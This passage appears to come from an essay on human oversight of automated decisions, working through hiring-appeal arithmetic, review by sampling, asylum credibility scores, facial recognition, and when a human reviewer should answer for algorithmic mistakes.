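In the hiring example, appeals could rescue more suitable applicants than a hurried review. On the earlier assumptions, a recruiter who skims all 1,200 red applications takes 30 hours and rescues 18 of the 60 suitable people. Suppose the employer tells the applicants that software rejected them, and 180 ask for a human review, including 30 of the suitable ones. Reading those 180 applications properly, at six minutes each, takes 18 hours. If the recruiter catches 70% of the suitable applicants among them, the appeals rescue 21 people.

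If only 15 of the suitable applicants appeal, she rescues 10 or 11, and skimming everything is better. The two methods do equally well when about 26 of the 60 appeal. The employer must also hold interview slots open until the appeals are over. EU data protection law allows this arrangement in hiring only in exceptional cases. Michigan's MIDAS shows how notice can fail. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and treated a failure to reply as grounds to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

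Sampling suits work such as sorting documents into folders. If 2% of the documents are in the wrong folder, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misfiled document. Checking a sample takes far less work than approving every document, and a misfiled document is easy to move. Sampling would be a poor substitute for reviewing every asylum refusal, because the ministry might discover a mistake after it had deported the applicant.

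A caseworker judging whether an asylum applicant is telling the truth may do better without an AI score she cannot check. She could still use AI for tasks whose results she can verify, such as finding a passage in the transcript. An organisation that removes the AI should also test how well its staff decide without it, because their decisions may be worse.

Sometimes removing the system means giving up the activity. No police force has enough officers to compare every face in a city with a watchlist, so a city that rejects live facial recognition also gives up that kind of surveillance. Green would prohibit such uses outright. Others may disagree about which uses are unjust, but requiring a reviewer's signature cannot resolve that disagreement.

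### What a reviewer should answer for

Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making her a scapegoat. A reviewer should therefore not be held responsible for what she could neither see nor change.

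A reviewer often has the information to spot a mistake or the authority to correct it, but not both. A recruiter who notices that the score penalises career breaks, but cannot override it, should answer for whether she reported the fault, not for the rejections. If she could override the score but the screen didn't show her the covering letter, she is not to blame for missing information in the letter. If she had the letter, the authority and enough time, but rejected the applicant without reading the letter, she is responsible for the mistake.

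The rule also covers choices made before the reviewer was involved. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter who can override a ranking but never considered what the system means by a "high performer". The firm can name her as the person who decided, and she can fairly answer for how she read an application, but someone else chose that definition and answers for it.

Some reviewers might use the rule as an excuse and claim that they never had time to look. The records that show whether a review was real can also help test that claim, since they show which documents the reviewer opened and how many files she had that day. Green would reduce reviewers' responsibility, without making them immune, according to whether the organisation should have used the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it. If the reviewer warned her manager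 that 90 seconds per application was too little and he kept the target, he should answer for the mistakes that a proper reading would have caught.
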